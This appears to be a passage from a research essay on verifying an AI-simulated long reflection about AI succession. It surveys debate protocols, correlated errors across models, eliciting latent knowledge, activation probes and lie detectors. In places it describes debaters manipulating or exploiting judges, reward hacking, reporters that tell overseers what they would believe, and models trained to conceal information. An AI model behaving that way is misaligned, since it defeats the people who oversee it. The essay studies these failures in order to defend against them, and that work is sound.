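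The operators could make the reflection more robust by having the simulated participants look for several separate arguments for each claim. If any one of three true subclaims is enough to establish the claim, ρ is 1, and the honest prover's payoff does not shrink with depth. But the challenger can dispute whether one is enough, which is itself a philosophical question. The arguments may also share a premise, such as a verdict from the 80th simulated year, and an error in that premise would undermine all three.

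Rejecting a sound argument for an irreversible step, such as AI succession, is usually better than accepting a bad one. But the protocol would reject a fragile argument against succession just as readily, so a long philosophical debate may end with no conclusion that the protocol can verify.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers so that researchers can tell whether the judges were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with people, tested 507 judges in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

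Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI system argued for one answer, which might be wrong, while the judge asked questions. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The 57.6% reached with debate is still far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. A weighted vote of several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

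AI judges benefited less. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. In groups of similar judges who deliberated together, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse. These results offer little support for replacing human judges with weaker AI models to save money.

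Debate can also help people judge politically contested facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate, and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. The gains were smaller among sceptical judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied how judges' existing beliefs distort this kind of oversight, although such beliefs would be hard to avoid in a dispute over AI rule.

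In debates on value questions, which have no answer key, the models' own opinions may affect which side wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models debate subjective questions, including moral ones, and found that they were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured. This could help the truth win on factual questions if the models know the facts, but in a debate about AI succession, the winning side could reflect the models' opinion instead of what people would conclude.

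According to Carro and colleagues' review of the evidence, debate improves weaker judges' accuracy when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debaters examining a simulated reflection would have this advantage, because they would have read the whole record and the judge almost none of it. Researchers could also test the skill that matters for fidelity by having debaters argue about how unpublished human panels voted, with the actual votes as the answer key.

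Debate may become less successful as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) describes earlier work that compared four kinds of oversight at the same gap in ability between overseer and overseen. Debate succeeded most often, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. The paper also cites mixed results from training. In one recent experiment, debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method, but in another, the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

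Prover-estimator debate has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was breaking down. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their debates were shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically, but it gives little evidence about how a frontier model would do.

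### When the people at the bottom are wrong

The proofs assume that human judgment at the end of a path is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right, and wondered whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral feelings.

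A prejudice most people share is more dangerous here than random mistakes, because its errors would cluster and could fall on the relatively few verdicts that can reverse even a stable conclusion.

A panel that rejects AI rule out of prejudice may be wrong about AI rule, but its vote is still accurate evidence of how such people vote, which is what a fidelity check needs. Testers can settle a debate about a simulated panel by observing a real one, so they don't need judges who can recognise the truth, as they would in a debate about physics. Results will still vary between panels, but testers can reduce this noise by using several.

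This reply works best when the simulation should match what actual people would conclude. If it should match what they would conclude under better conditions, those conditions might remove the panel's prejudice. People also have to judge more than the bottom sub-debates. When the challenger objects that three subclaims do not support the claim above them, a panel vote on a brief cannot settle the objection, so the judges have to assess the reasoning themselves.

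Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or identifying the kinds of question that people judge badly and not relying on debate for those questions. The weighted votes in the study by Carro and colleagues are some evidence for the first two suggestions. The third is risky in a simulated reflection, because the conclusion may depend on questions that people judge badly, such as those about religious objections to AI rule.

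### Manipulation that only another AI system would notice

A very capable debater might win without lying, by influencing the judge in ways the judge can't detect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that truthful evidence can lead people to different interpretations depending on how a debater frames it, and that a debate that reaches the right verdict can still steer the judge's later decisions. For example, a defender could accurately quote a mother in the 140th simulated year whose child was saved by an AI-run hospital, but choose her from thousands of residents because her story moves people most.

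The usual answer is that an equally capable opponent would notice. If the defender composes a thousand statements and sends the most persuasive one, the challenger can estimate how persuasive it is too, and warn the judge. The challenger could quote residents with the opposite experience, or point out how unusual the mother's story was. Irving and colleagues add that short statements limit how much influence either side can exert before the other replies. Barnes and Christiano's rules also let a debater dispute the overall impression that a set of true statements creates.

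But the challenger can more easily notice that a statement is persuasive than show that it is manipulative, since good arguments are persuasive too. The challenger can often point to a false step in a physics argument, but people disagree about which kinds of reasoning are reliable in moral philosophy, so a judge may be unable to tell a warning about manipulation from an attempt to dismiss a good argument. If the challenger objected to every statement that changed the judge's mind, the debate could never correct a mistaken belief.

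Testers can avoid part of the problem by letting the debaters choose the path but showing the final panel only the brief. A persuasive debater could then influence which sub-debate the panel considers but not how it votes. This does not help if the brief itself is slanted, or if the dispute is about whether subclaims support a claim, because the judges then need to hear the arguments.

The easiest way to give the defender an equally capable opponent is to use two copies of the same model. If both are copies of the simulator, the challenger can use whatever the simulator has learned about people, but it will also share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that devout people will drop their objection to AI succession after four polite exchanges, a challenger copied from it will make the same prediction and will have no reason to choose that sub-debate.

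## Comparing simulators built by independent teams

A challenger developed separately from the simulator might notice the simulator's mistake about devout people, which a copy of the simulator would repeat. Outsiders can check the whole reflection in the same way by asking several teams to build their own simulators and comparing the results.

The teams should share as little as possible. One might train an open-weight model on interviews with ordinary people. Another might start from a model that learned mostly from Chinese text. A third might track opinions with equations fitted to survey data, and use a language model only to write the arguments. The test could then go as follows:

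1. Every team gets the same starting brief and the same assumptions about wars, inventions and who deliberates with whom.
2. Each team runs the reflection 100 times and publishes a fingerprint of its results before seeing anyone else's, so that no team can adjust its results to match.
3. Outsiders compare the share of runs that accept AI succession, and the reasons the participants give.
4. If the results differ, outsiders look for the earliest sub-debate at which the simulators diverge.

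The last step takes care because even two runs of the same simulator soon diverge by chance. Outsiders can take one recorded history and give each of its briefs, in order, to each simulator 100 times. Both simulators start from the same past, so a difference that persists over repeated runs must come from how they portray people. If the acceptance rate is around 60%, gaps of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, and outsiders should rerun any brief with a larger gap to confirm it.

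Tracing a disagreement between simulators to its cause can turn a dispute about the distant future into one that living people can settle. Two simulators might disagree about succession in year 300 because the devout participants drop their religious objection in year 5 in 70% of one simulator's runs but only 20% of the other's. Human panels can discuss the year 5 brief.

Varying the wording, speaking order or cast of a single simulator takes fewer resources than building several independently. These variations are worth trying because a conclusion that depends on who speaks first is fragile. But a bias from the simulator's training can persist through all of them, just as it can through plain reruns.

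*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the errors in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if both came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. If the errors of *n* estimates have correlation ρ, the estimates are together worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty estimates from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty with the correlation found between different models are worth about 1.7.

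### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of three simulators returns the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But if three quarters of each simulator's errors come from mistakes common to all three, they are all wrong about 15% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Three quarters of error shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 51.2% | 70.9% |
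| All three wrong | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Number of independent simulators they are worth | 3 | 1.2 |

A single simulator is wrong 20% of the time. When simulators share errors, agreement from two more lowers the chance of a mistake by only 2.5 percentage points.

Adding simulators can even make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If ten simulators share errors in this way, their unanimous verdicts are wrong about 24% of the time. When the consensus would be correct, at least one of the ten will often make its own mistake and disagree, but a shared mistake leaves them unanimous.

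### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses whichever output the majority of programs produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

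Early calculations of the reliability of multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

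Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared failures occurred across both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. Simulator teams might similarly fail in the same place without sharing any code or data, for example when predicting how religious conviction changes over ten generations,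 which is hard for anyone.

The experiment used students and one fairly small program. It shows that reliability figures based on independence can be far too optimistic, but not that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that several simulators fail together on fewer than one brief in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 briefs without a joint failure.

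### How similar language models' mistakes are

Simulator teams would probably have more in common than those students did, because most language models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

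Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, which would suit simulators whose verdicts vary between runs.

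The trend continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did.

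Mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one. But on the same questions, a majority vote of three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, while a vote of six frontier and five small models was right 91.5% of the time. A simulator could easily be very different from the others just because it is bad, so independence is useful only if each simulator is also reasonably accurate.

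Forecasting is closer to what a simulator does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of simulators don't determine how often all the simulators are wrong at once. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of brief. Three simulators might all be right on one kind, with a different pair wrong on each of the other three. Or they might all be wrong on one kind, with a different single simulator wrong on each of the others. In both cases, each simulator is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three are never wrong together in the first case, while in the second they are wrong together a quarter of the time.

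Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in real models. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The rate is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, but it suggests that teams should report joint failures as well as pairwise ones.

Some models make much more similar errors than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the error patterns of one group of frontier models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in a fact-checking experiment, a large Qwen model's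 errors were more similar to those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than to those of a smaller Qwen model.

None of these studies tested simulated deliberation. The nearest evidence is the Korean study, in which all six models ended with a majority for halting the reactors, while the real panel favoured resuming construction.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes. Testers could do this with the human panels they already need. Two simulators that are each wrong on 20% of 300 briefs should both be wrong on about 12 of them if their errors are independent, and on about 46 if three quarters of the error is shared.

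Testers need several panels per brief, because a single unusual panel can make both simulators look wrong. If, for each brief, 89% of possible panels would accept the claim, two simulators that vary exactly as real panels do would both differ from a single panel on about 29 of the 300 briefs, even though neither is faulty.

### When a shared result counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued about what agreement between imperfect models can show. The biologist Richard Levins defended relying on such agreement in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. A result that appears in all of them does not depend on the details of any one simplification.

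For example, three quite different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. A standard growth equation implies that species with faster natural growth have smaller average populations, but this result is fragile because adding a term for outside predators can reverse it.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that treating agreement among models as evidence tries to confirm a claim about the world without new observations, and works only in unusual circumstances. If people knew that at least one of three simulators was right, agreement among all three would show that their shared answer was right. But nobody knows that, and all three might be wrong for the same reason, such as assuming that people give up religious objections after hearing good arguments.

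Levins's view rests on the intuition that agreement between models would be a remarkable coincidence if their shared conclusion were false. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, tests this intuition by comparing models to bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, the person probably does, because their weight causes the readings. A mathematical model has no such causal link to the truth of its conclusion, so that truth doesn't by itself explain why the models agree.

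Agreement between language models about present opinion is some evidence that they are right, because what people think today influences the text the models learn from. This is a bit like several scales agreeing because they weigh the same object. But no one from the 140th simulated year has written anything, so agreement about what a person in that year would think has to come from patterns that the models extend from earlier text, and they may all extend them in the same wrong way.

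In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg answers Orzack and Sober with a more modest claim, that agreement can identify a robust theorem linking a structure the models share to a result. For simulators, the theorem might be "if people give up objections after hearing good arguments, most populations eventually accept succession". Agreement among otherwise different simulators would support this conditional, but testers would still need human panels to find out whether people do give up their objections after hearing good arguments.

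The philosopher Wendy Parker examined the same problem for climate predictions. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), she concluded that none of the arguments she considered showed that a prediction was likely to be true, or deserved much more confidence, because the models of the time agreed on it. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement can support a claim even if the models aren't strictly independent, as long as they are more likely to agree on the claim if it is true than if it is false.

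The three simulators with shared errors pass this test. They are unanimously right 70.9% of the time and unanimously wrong 15.0%, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. The ratio is 4 to 1 for a single simulator and 64 to 1 for three independent ones. Dethier is right that agreement can still be evidence, but here nearly all of that evidence comes from the first simulator.

Dethier's argument also assumes that each model does better than a coin flip, which is reasonable for climate models because scientists have checked them extensively against observations. Simulators have no comparable record on moral change over generations. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6-sol's personas reversed the differences between groups about as often as they got them right.

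Agreement is also more informative for some questions than for others. If estimates of support for succession from three simulators are 56%, 58% and 59%, that is some evidence that a majority would support it. But the estimates don't help in choosing between "50 to 60%" and "55 to 65%", because all three fit both ranges.

### Choosing between two simulators with few panels

When two simulators disagree, testers need an efficient way to find out which is better. The method in *Refereed Learning* lets a referee compare two opaque models when true answers are hard to obtain. Two provers who know much more about the models help the referee, and at least one of them must be honest. Each team could act as a prover for its own simulator.

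Only briefs on which the two simulators disagree can show which is better, because when they agree, a human panel's verdict counts equally for or against both. Suppose they disagree on 1% of the 59,049 sub-debates, or about 590. A random sample of 300 would contain only about three of these. If testers instead use all 300 panels on disputed briefs, and the panels side with one simulator 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, which is small enough to identify the better simulator.

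Testers can find the disputed briefs in one record by running both simulators on all of them. This would be impossible for every brief that a reflection might produce, so the provers do the search and the referee checks their work:

1. One prover states how many briefs are in dispute, and how many of those are in each half of the list.
2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The rival prover points to that half.
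3. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts of the list until one brief is left. The referee runs both simulators on it and sees whether the claim was true.

Repeated halving keeps the search short, as in refereed delegation. The same procedure lets the referee draw a disputed brief at random. For example, the referee might ask for number 412 of the 590 disputed briefs. The prover names a brief, and the rival can challenge the answer if the number of disputed briefs before it isn't 411.

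The provers can also supply the true answers. If they disagree on a brief, the referee looks up its true answer, then relies on the prover who got it right. The referee therefore needs to look up only one answer to choose, with high probability, a model that makes at most slightly more errors than the better one.

One verdict from a human panel would not be enough, because a team might honestly report that its own panel accepted a claim and the referee's panel might then reject it by chance. The provers would have to report the majority verdict of many panels, and the referee would have to hold several to check it. With a few hundred panels available, it is more practical to concentrate them on disputed briefs.

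Simulators that predict shares of support can disagree by different amounts, so *Refereed Learning* makes a case more likely to be chosen the further apart the two models' predictions are. If one simulator predicts 80% support on a brief and the other predicts 40%, at least one of them must be wrong by 20 points or more, so it makes sense to run more panels on that brief than on one where they predict 58% and 60%. The guarantee is weaker here because the chosen model's average error can be slightly more than three times the better model's.

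The method also requires the referee to know how common each kind of brief is, and the provers may have to compare the models on every possible case, which in general takes exponential time. The method shows only which simulator is better. If both misrepresent devout people in the same way, none of the 300 panels will discuss the briefs about religion, because the simulators won't disagree on them. Testers should therefore keep some panels for briefs on which the simulators agree. Finding no faults in a random sample of 100 such briefs would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of them contain shared faults.

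### When disagreement is the more useful result

Disagreement between simulators can reveal an error before anyone holds a panel. If two simulators predict 90% and 40% acceptance for the same population under the same conditions, at least one is wrong. If both predict 90%, they may be right or may share an error.

When simulators disagree, a majority vote may pick the wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. If four simulators predict that devout participants will drop their objection and one predicts that they will keep it, the brief is still worth giving to a panel.

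Some safety systems stop when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two programs and disconnect if the outputs stay too far apart. On part of the Swedish railway network, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. The equivalent for AI succession would be to delay it when simulators disagree. But an opponent could then block succession indefinitely by submitting a bad simulator, so each simulator would first have to pass tests against human panels.

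Stopping at every disagreement would also be a mistake, because two perfectly faithful simulators can reach opposite conclusions through path dependence if each runs only once. Comparing 100 runs from each removes most of this problem.

If the shares still differ, the teams can exchange histories, so that each simulator continues from the other's records at year 100. If histories that are friendly to AI at year 100 usually end in acceptance in both simulators, and hostile ones in rejection, then both model later generations' response to their past in the same way. Their shares differ because one simulator produces friendly first centuries more often, and panels can test at least the early part of that difference. If one simulator ends in acceptance whatever history it receives, while the other's outcome depends on the history, then the simulators differ in whether the effects of early accidents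 fade.

A panel of living people cannot directly settle that second disagreement, because it concerns people born long after year 100. The simulators could also agree about these people and be wrong. If they have all learned the same false pattern about how convictions fade over generations, their conclusions will match, and comparing their outputs will not expose the error.

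## Finding out what the simulator knows but does not report

Comparing outputs also misses anything a simulator has learned but does not use in its record. For instance, all six models in the Korean study could name the outcome of the Shin-Kori poll, but their simulated panels ended on the opposite side.

A plain question was enough there, presumably because the models had read about the poll in training. A long reflection has no published outcome to recall. Suppose that in the fifth simulated year, a group of devout participants votes nine to three to drop its objection to AI succession, even though the simulator's internal state (the numbers it calculates as it writes) contains an estimate that only 20% of real groups would do so. The simulator may have written that result because its developers trained it on ratings of its debates, and the raters liked people who gave way to good arguments.

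A proof of the run would pass, and other simulators trained on similar ratings might produce the same vote. A human panel given this sub-debate would expose the fault, but a random sample of sub-debates would almost certainly not include this one. An inspector who could read the simulator's estimate would find the fault without a panel.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows but would otherwise leave out. Here, a simulator "knows" something only in the sense that its internal state carries the information and its predictions can draw on it.

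### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce perfect footage.

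To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train it on simple cases in which people know what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

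- The direct translator converts what the predictor has represented into terms that people understand. If the diamond is a fake, it answers that the real one is gone.
- The belief imitator (Christiano and colleagues call it the "human simulator") works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the fake looks real, it answers that the diamond is safe.

They give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so the training data cannot separate them. If people label some cases wrongly, the belief imitator even fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

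With better data, a belief imitator has to be more sophisticated to pass, but it can still pass. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would fail on these cases, but one that draws the best conclusion any person could draw from the footage would pass. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more kinds of tampering, but a reporter could then imitate those better-informed people.

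Christiano and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if debate and similar methods worked as well as anyone could hope. Training may give the predictor knowledge that people and their assistants could not acquire with a similar amount of computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one to explain why they fold that way. A simulator might likewise predict how religious conviction passes from parents to children even if no debater could describe the pattern. But ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so a method that ARC rejects might still work in practice.

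The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes an idea, given an honourable mention, that starts from two worlds with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The belief imitator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with some hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

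### Two forecasts of opinion

Inspectors of a simulated reflection would ask, "Would a real panel with this brief have accepted this premise?" Unlike the owner of the vault, they can hold real panels on some briefs and train the reporter on the actual votes. A reporter that only repeats what the transcript would lead a reader to believe would then fail on any brief where the transcript is convincing but wrong.

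But it would be only one alternative to an honest reporter. The table shows what three reporters might answer when inspectors ask, for each of two briefs, what share of real people would accept the premise.

| What the reporter gives as its answer | Year 5, where panels can check | Year 140, where they cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulator's own estimate | 20% | 30% |
| What inspectors would believe after reading the record | 75% | 75% |
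| What inspectors would believe after every check they can make | 20% | 75% |

Training on panel votes rules out the reporter in the middle row. It cannot distinguish between the other two because they give the same answer wherever a panel is possible, even though their answers for year 140 are very different.

These reporters are harder to tell apart in a simulated reflection than in the vault. In the vault, the position of a diamond and a person's belief about it are different kinds of fact, so a developer would have reason to be suspicious of a reporter that relied heavily on the predictor's model of people. In the reflection, the honest answer is itself a forecast of human opinion. The simulator would use much of the same knowledge to predict how devout people vote and what inspectors will believe about that vote, so a reporter could switch from one forecast to the other without any change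 that an outsider would notice.

The wording of the question matters too, because in year 140 "a real panel" could mean people alive today who have read the brief, or people who grew up in AI-run cities. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to narrow ELK, which covers concrete questions with unambiguous answers. A question about living people fits that description, but it is much less clear that one about people who will never exist does. Christiano and colleagues accept that asking an AI system about worlds that never happen may be a separate unsolved problem. Inspectors could ask about each group separately. If the simulator answered 20% for the first and 70% for the second, they would at least know that its verdict depended on a change of mind that no panel could reproduce.

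### Waiting for people instead of predicting them

The ARC report also contains a proposal for using honest answers to define what people want through their own later deliberation. It is a new version of the indirect normativity that Christiano formalised in 2012, and it works through a chain of delegates:

1. An AI system predicts the worlds to which its possible actions would lead. A person asks concrete questions about themselves a day later in each world, for instance whether they have eaten, whether they are safe, and whether someone has replaced them with a double.
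2. The person picks the future self, or the other person, to whom they would most like to delegate.
3. That delegate picks the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI system takes the action that, by its prediction, the last delegate would like best.

Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future until they have had time to understand it. Small errors could still add up. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk whenever they make a choice that affects who they will be tomorrow.

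The proposal needs much less prediction than a simulated long reflection. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any AI system to predict in detail what distant generations will think, only to recognise that they would be unhappy to find themselves dead or powerless. The system can then keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf, and wait for them to decide. There is no need to know in advance whether humanity would accept AI succession, and there is good reason to postpone succession. Christiano and colleagues say that their definition is not meant to be precise or necessarily desirable. It also assumes that AI systems which wait for people can compete with ones that don't.

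Honest answers to narrow questions would not reveal subtle manipulation. In one of the report's examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing along the way looks wrong. The report suggests comparing many possible futures that looked equally good beforehand. In nearly all of them the person sees a different advertisement and does not care about paperclips, so the manipulated future stands out.

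Comparing futures works only if manipulation is rare among them. Inspectors of a simulation could use the same method to catch a single lucky speech in year 80 that changes the rest of the reflection, because most reruns would lack the speech. But they would miss a bias shared by every rerun.

### Reading the simulator's activations

Researchers have also tried to read what a language model represents from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They usually use a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a score. They fit the probe on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements about cities, and then apply it to new text.

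Role-play makes this difficult, because a simulator spends the whole reflection writing in other people's voices. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They tested it on falsehoods those people would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether. After ordinary training on in-character answers, the probe's score for these falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. After training that also had the model reflect on itself in character, the score moved 12% of the way, and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time when challenged.

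This is fairly encouraging for inspectors, since a simulator that plays its participants without fully adopting their views should keep a separate picture of the world that inspectors can read. It also suggests a trade-off, because training the simulator to adopt those views more fully might make the debates more lifelike but reduce the knowledge that inspectors want to recover.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes recover what a model would state outside the role. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

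| How researchers trained the probe | True and false answers under different prompts | Both under the same persona prompt | True answer breaks a formatting instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| On paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| On answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
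| On facts, plus questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first column of results, a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell below chance when both kinds of answer followed the same prompt. The last column shows that the three older probes largely tracked whether the model had followed instructions. That would be a serious fault here, because a simulator can follow its instructions by writing a vote that is well-formed but unrealistic.

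The probe in the bottom row, designed by von Klinski and colleagues, avoids this fault because its training included cases where truth and obedience conflict. But they expect there are other misleading patterns that researchers haven't found yet. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for such patterns and still scored only 0.17 under a shared persona prompt. The experiments also used single questions, whereas a participant in a simulated reflection may speak for years.

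Even with a perfect truth probe, inspectors would need to test whether the simulator represents "most real panels with this brief would accept AI rule" as true, rather than "AI rule is just". They could add the sentence about panels after a transcript and read the activations there, using a probe trained on briefs with known panel votes. The probe might still track what inspectors would believe, for the same reason that a reporter might.

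### Falsehoods that come from training

If raters have made a simulator's participants too agreeable, the fault comes from training rather than a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that lies are much harder to detect when they come from training. Three detectors that used activations or next-word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but 0.50 to 0.65 on 13 models trained to conceal something. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

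One of those models had learned to assume that the user was a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used feminine forms but denied having any information about the user's gender. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. A convincing but unrealistic debate would be such a case.

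Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has that goal" with at least 95% confidence. The weak hope is that detectors could help auditors decide where to look. Testing is also circular, because to show that a detector works, researchers must be certain that a model believes the opposite of what it states, and they can be certain only if they have already detected the belief in some other way.

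Even if only the weak hope holds, testers could need fewer panels. Suppose 1% of the sub-debates, or 590, are faulty because the simulator's record contradicts its own estimate. If testers choose 300 at random, they can expect three faulty ones. If they choose 300 from those flagged by a detector that is right 65% of the time on both faulty and sound sub-debates, they can expect five or six. A detector that is right 85% of the time would raise that to about 16. The gain is small because sound sub-debates are so common that most flags are false alarms.

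### Extracting a planted secret

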